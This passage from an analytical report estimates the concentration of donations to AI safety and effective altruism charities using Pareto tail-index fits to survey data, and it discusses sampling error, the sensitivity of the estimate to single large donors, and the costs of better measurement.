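Here m is the smallest gift and a is the tail index. A lower a means that very large gifts are more common. A donor belongs to the top fraction p by giving more than h = m × p^(−1/a). Donors above h supply (h / m)^(1 − a) of the money, so the top fraction p gives

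p^(1 − 1/a)

In the 2020 EA Survey, 1.3% of respondents gave 60% of the money. Solving for a gives

1 − 1/a = ln 0.60 / ln 0.013 ≈ 0.118, so a ≈ 1.13

Counting only respondents who reported a gift raises p to 2.3%, but raises a only to 1.16. In national data, Duquette and colleagues found that about 2% of individuals' major gifts were worth $1 million or more and that these supplied at least 70% of the dollars, which also implies a low a, of about 1.10 or less.

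When a is between 1 and 2, the average gift is finite but the variance is infinite. Halving a survey's typical error ordinarily takes four times as many respondents. With an a of 1.13, the error shrinks in proportion to n^−0.118, where n is the number of respondents, so halving it takes about 360 times as many. The survey would need to increase the number of people stating their donations from 1,423 to more than 500,000, around seventy times the estimated number of active effective altruists in 2020.

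Samples also tend to make giving look less concentrated than it is, because most of them miss the largest donors. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) simulated a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.1, where the top 1% truly hold 66% of the total. The measured share averaged only 41% in samples of 1,000, and 61% even in samples of 100 million. The survey's 60% is therefore probably too low for the movement as a whole. A larger survey could also appear to show growing dependence on rich donors even if only the number of respondents had changed.

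#### Adding or removing $5 million

If the 2025 estimate missed one non-billionaire who gave $5 million directly to a charity, adding that person would raise the share from 7.0% to 7.8%. Removing a donor who gave the same amount would lower it to 6.2%. The effect is proportionally much larger if the three wealthy pools are excluded, because the share is then only 2.8%. One more such donor would raise it to 3.7%, and one fewer would lower it to 2.0%.

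The survey-based estimate is far more sensitive, because the analyst multiplies each reported gift to account for people who did not answer. Suppose one more respondent in 2020 had reported giving $5 million to MIRI. The total for the movement would have risen from $43.6 million to $64.0 million, and the proportion going to long-term and AI charities from 13.5% to 67%. Together, these changes would have raised the estimate for such charities from $5.9 million to

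0.67 × $64.0 million ≈ $43 million

The effective altruism community could plausibly include a donor who gives more than $5 million. Extending the fitted curve beyond the survey's top 1%, who each gave at least $89,560, predicts 0.8 such donors among 7,400 active effective altruists, counting gifts to all causes. It predicts only 0.15 among the 1,423 who answered the survey. Most surveys of this size would therefore miss such a donor, and the occasional survey that included one would give a far higher total.

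Rethink Priorities reports that the 429 people who named their charities gave an average of $975 to long-term and AI charities, with a standard deviation of $9,964. The standard error is $481, about half the average, so a conventional 95% interval for their combined gifts of $418,403 runs from about $14,000 to $823,000. Even this range is probably too narrow, because the standard deviation would rise sharply if the sample included another very large donor.

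#### Why the fit is rough

A single Pareto curve fits the survey badly outside the tail. If a were 1.13 and the median gift were the survey's $528, the top 1% would start at about $16,700, less than a fifth of the actual threshold. Comparing the thresholds for the top 10% and the top 1% instead gives an a of 1.05, which would mean the top 1.3% gave 82% of the money. Many respondents also gave nothing, which is impossible under a Pareto distribution, and others gave close to 10% of their income because of a pledge.

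The tail index also varies by type of charity. Gottesman, Reagan and Dodds studied gifts to six institutions, including a university, a hospital and a theatre, in *Collective Philanthropy* (2013). Their results imply indices from about 0.7 to 1.5, though they stress that the power law is only an approximation. Each institution's index stayed fairly stable from year to year, and the differences between types of charity probably arise because richer people prefer different causes. An index based on gifts to all causes may therefore be wrong for AI safety.

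The true variance in gift size is finite because no non-billionaire can give a billion dollars. But that limit is thousands of times higher than the gifts a survey usually records, so in practice it does little to narrow the estimates.

### Which errors push the estimate up or down

Anonymous gifts, unreported direct gifts and donors outside effective altruism all make estimates too low. Even with confidential tax data, Duquette and colleagues could not classify the donors of $12.3 billion, or 2.6% of major gifts, partly because charities had entered "anonymous" or something similar. The problem may well be worse in AI safety. Manifund notes that Lightcone Commons no longer lists its two large anonymous donors.

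Small direct gifts are easy to miss. Duquette and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the money individuals give comes in amounts below Schedule B's $5,000 threshold. Household surveys can also miss large gifts because they rarely reach rich people. Respondents may also leave out grants from a donor-advised fund because they don't think of that money as theirs.

Leaving out donors outside the effective altruism movement affects the EA Survey most. The 2025 estimate partly avoids this problem because it draws on records from charities and funds, which include gifts from anyone.

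British tax relief causes a smaller mismatch. The government adds 25% to eligible gifts through Gift Aid, and Rethink Priorities notes that British respondents may leave this out of the amounts they report. British respondents gave about 41% of the money in the survey, so charities could have received up to 10% more than respondents reported. This extra money should not count as individual giving, however, because it comes from the government.

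Other errors make estimates too high, but in the 2025 figures they are fairly small:

- Double counting: if all the AI safety money on national platforms also appeared in other rows, removing it would lower the share from 7.0% to 6.6%.
- Matching grants: crediting SFF's $1.6 million match for MIRI to individuals would raise the share to 7.2%.
- Pledges counted as payments: the average planned gift in the EA Survey was over $2,000 higher than the average actual gift, so using plans for 2019 would overstate giving by more than a quarter.
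- Generous non-response factors: assuming that 20% of effective altruists take the survey, instead of 30%, raises the survey-based estimate by half.

In the 2025 estimate, the $16.7 million from sources other than the wealthy pools is more likely to be too low than too high. Double counting can't inflate the estimate by more than the money in the records, and the four rows for public funds and platforms total only $9 million, but there is no such limit on gifts missing from the records. The $24.2 million credited to the pools could be wrong in either direction. The survey-based estimates could be too, because a generous non-response factor may offset the missing donors.

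### What better measurement would cost

Capping outliers is the easiest remedy, since anyone with the survey data could do it in a few hours. Rethink Priorities already does this in some comparisons. British respondents were about 11% of the sample but gave 41% of the money, and the difference disappeared when the analysts capped gifts at $100,000. *Asymptotic theory and statistical inference for the samples problems with heavy-tailed data* (2025) found that trimming extreme values made estimates from Pareto data much more reliable.

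But capping gifts at $100,000 would remove at least 36% of what the survey's respondents gave. The choice of cutoff can also be fairly arbitrary. Giving What We Can set its limit for people without a pledge at about $140,000 because the smallest major donor it had surveyed in that group gave that amount.

A better method would use the survey only for gifts up to $100,000 and count larger gifts individually. The standard error of the capped average could not exceed about 13%, though this excludes bias from who chooses to respond. Most of the remaining error would come from large donors missing from the individual count.

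Charities could report medians and donor counts beside totals with almost no extra work, because they already have the data. This would stop readers from mistaking the average gift for a typical one. The median should cover only people who gave, because the median gift to long-term and AI charities was zero among survey respondents who named their charities. Donor counts from different charities would still overlap.

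Neither figure corrects a wrong total. The size of the largest gift would be more useful because it shows how much the total depends on one person. However, some charities would withhold it to protect the donor's privacy.

Matching records across sources takes much more work. Schedule B contains names but no taxpayer numbers, so Duquette and colleagues trained software to classify donors by name and checked the largest ones by hand. They still could not distinguish donor-advised funds from foundations, or living donors from estates. Researchers without access to the confidential returns would have to match public grant lists by recipient, amount and date.

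Manifund's Trace database would be a good place to start because its code and data are free to reuse. Manifund draws on both SFF's grants and Tallinn's own list of donations, so these records need checking for duplicates. A month of a researcher's time would cost about $25,000, assuming a full cost of $300,000 a year. That seems poor value for estimating the share, because double counting accounts for at most $22 million of the 2025 total, and removing all of it would raise the share only from 7.0% to 7.2%. The people who give through donor-advised funds would still be unknown.

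Asking charities for their income by size of gift would help more. Each could report how much it received from individuals in gifts under $10,000, from $10,000 to $1 million, and over $1 million, with separate lines for foundations, employer matches, and donor-advised funds whose holders the charity knows. If fifty charities each spent a day on this, the staff time would cost about $58,000 at the same rate. A month to collect and check the answers would bring the total to roughly $83,000.

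Some error would remain, because people who give to several charities could appear in too low a band, and one missing reply could leave out a $5 million donor. Charities also can't identify the people behind a grant from a pooled fund, so the funds would need to answer as well. The share could be anywhere from 2.8% to 17.1% depending on who the donors to AISTOF, Astralis and Longview are, so replies from those three would help more than replies from dozens of small charities.
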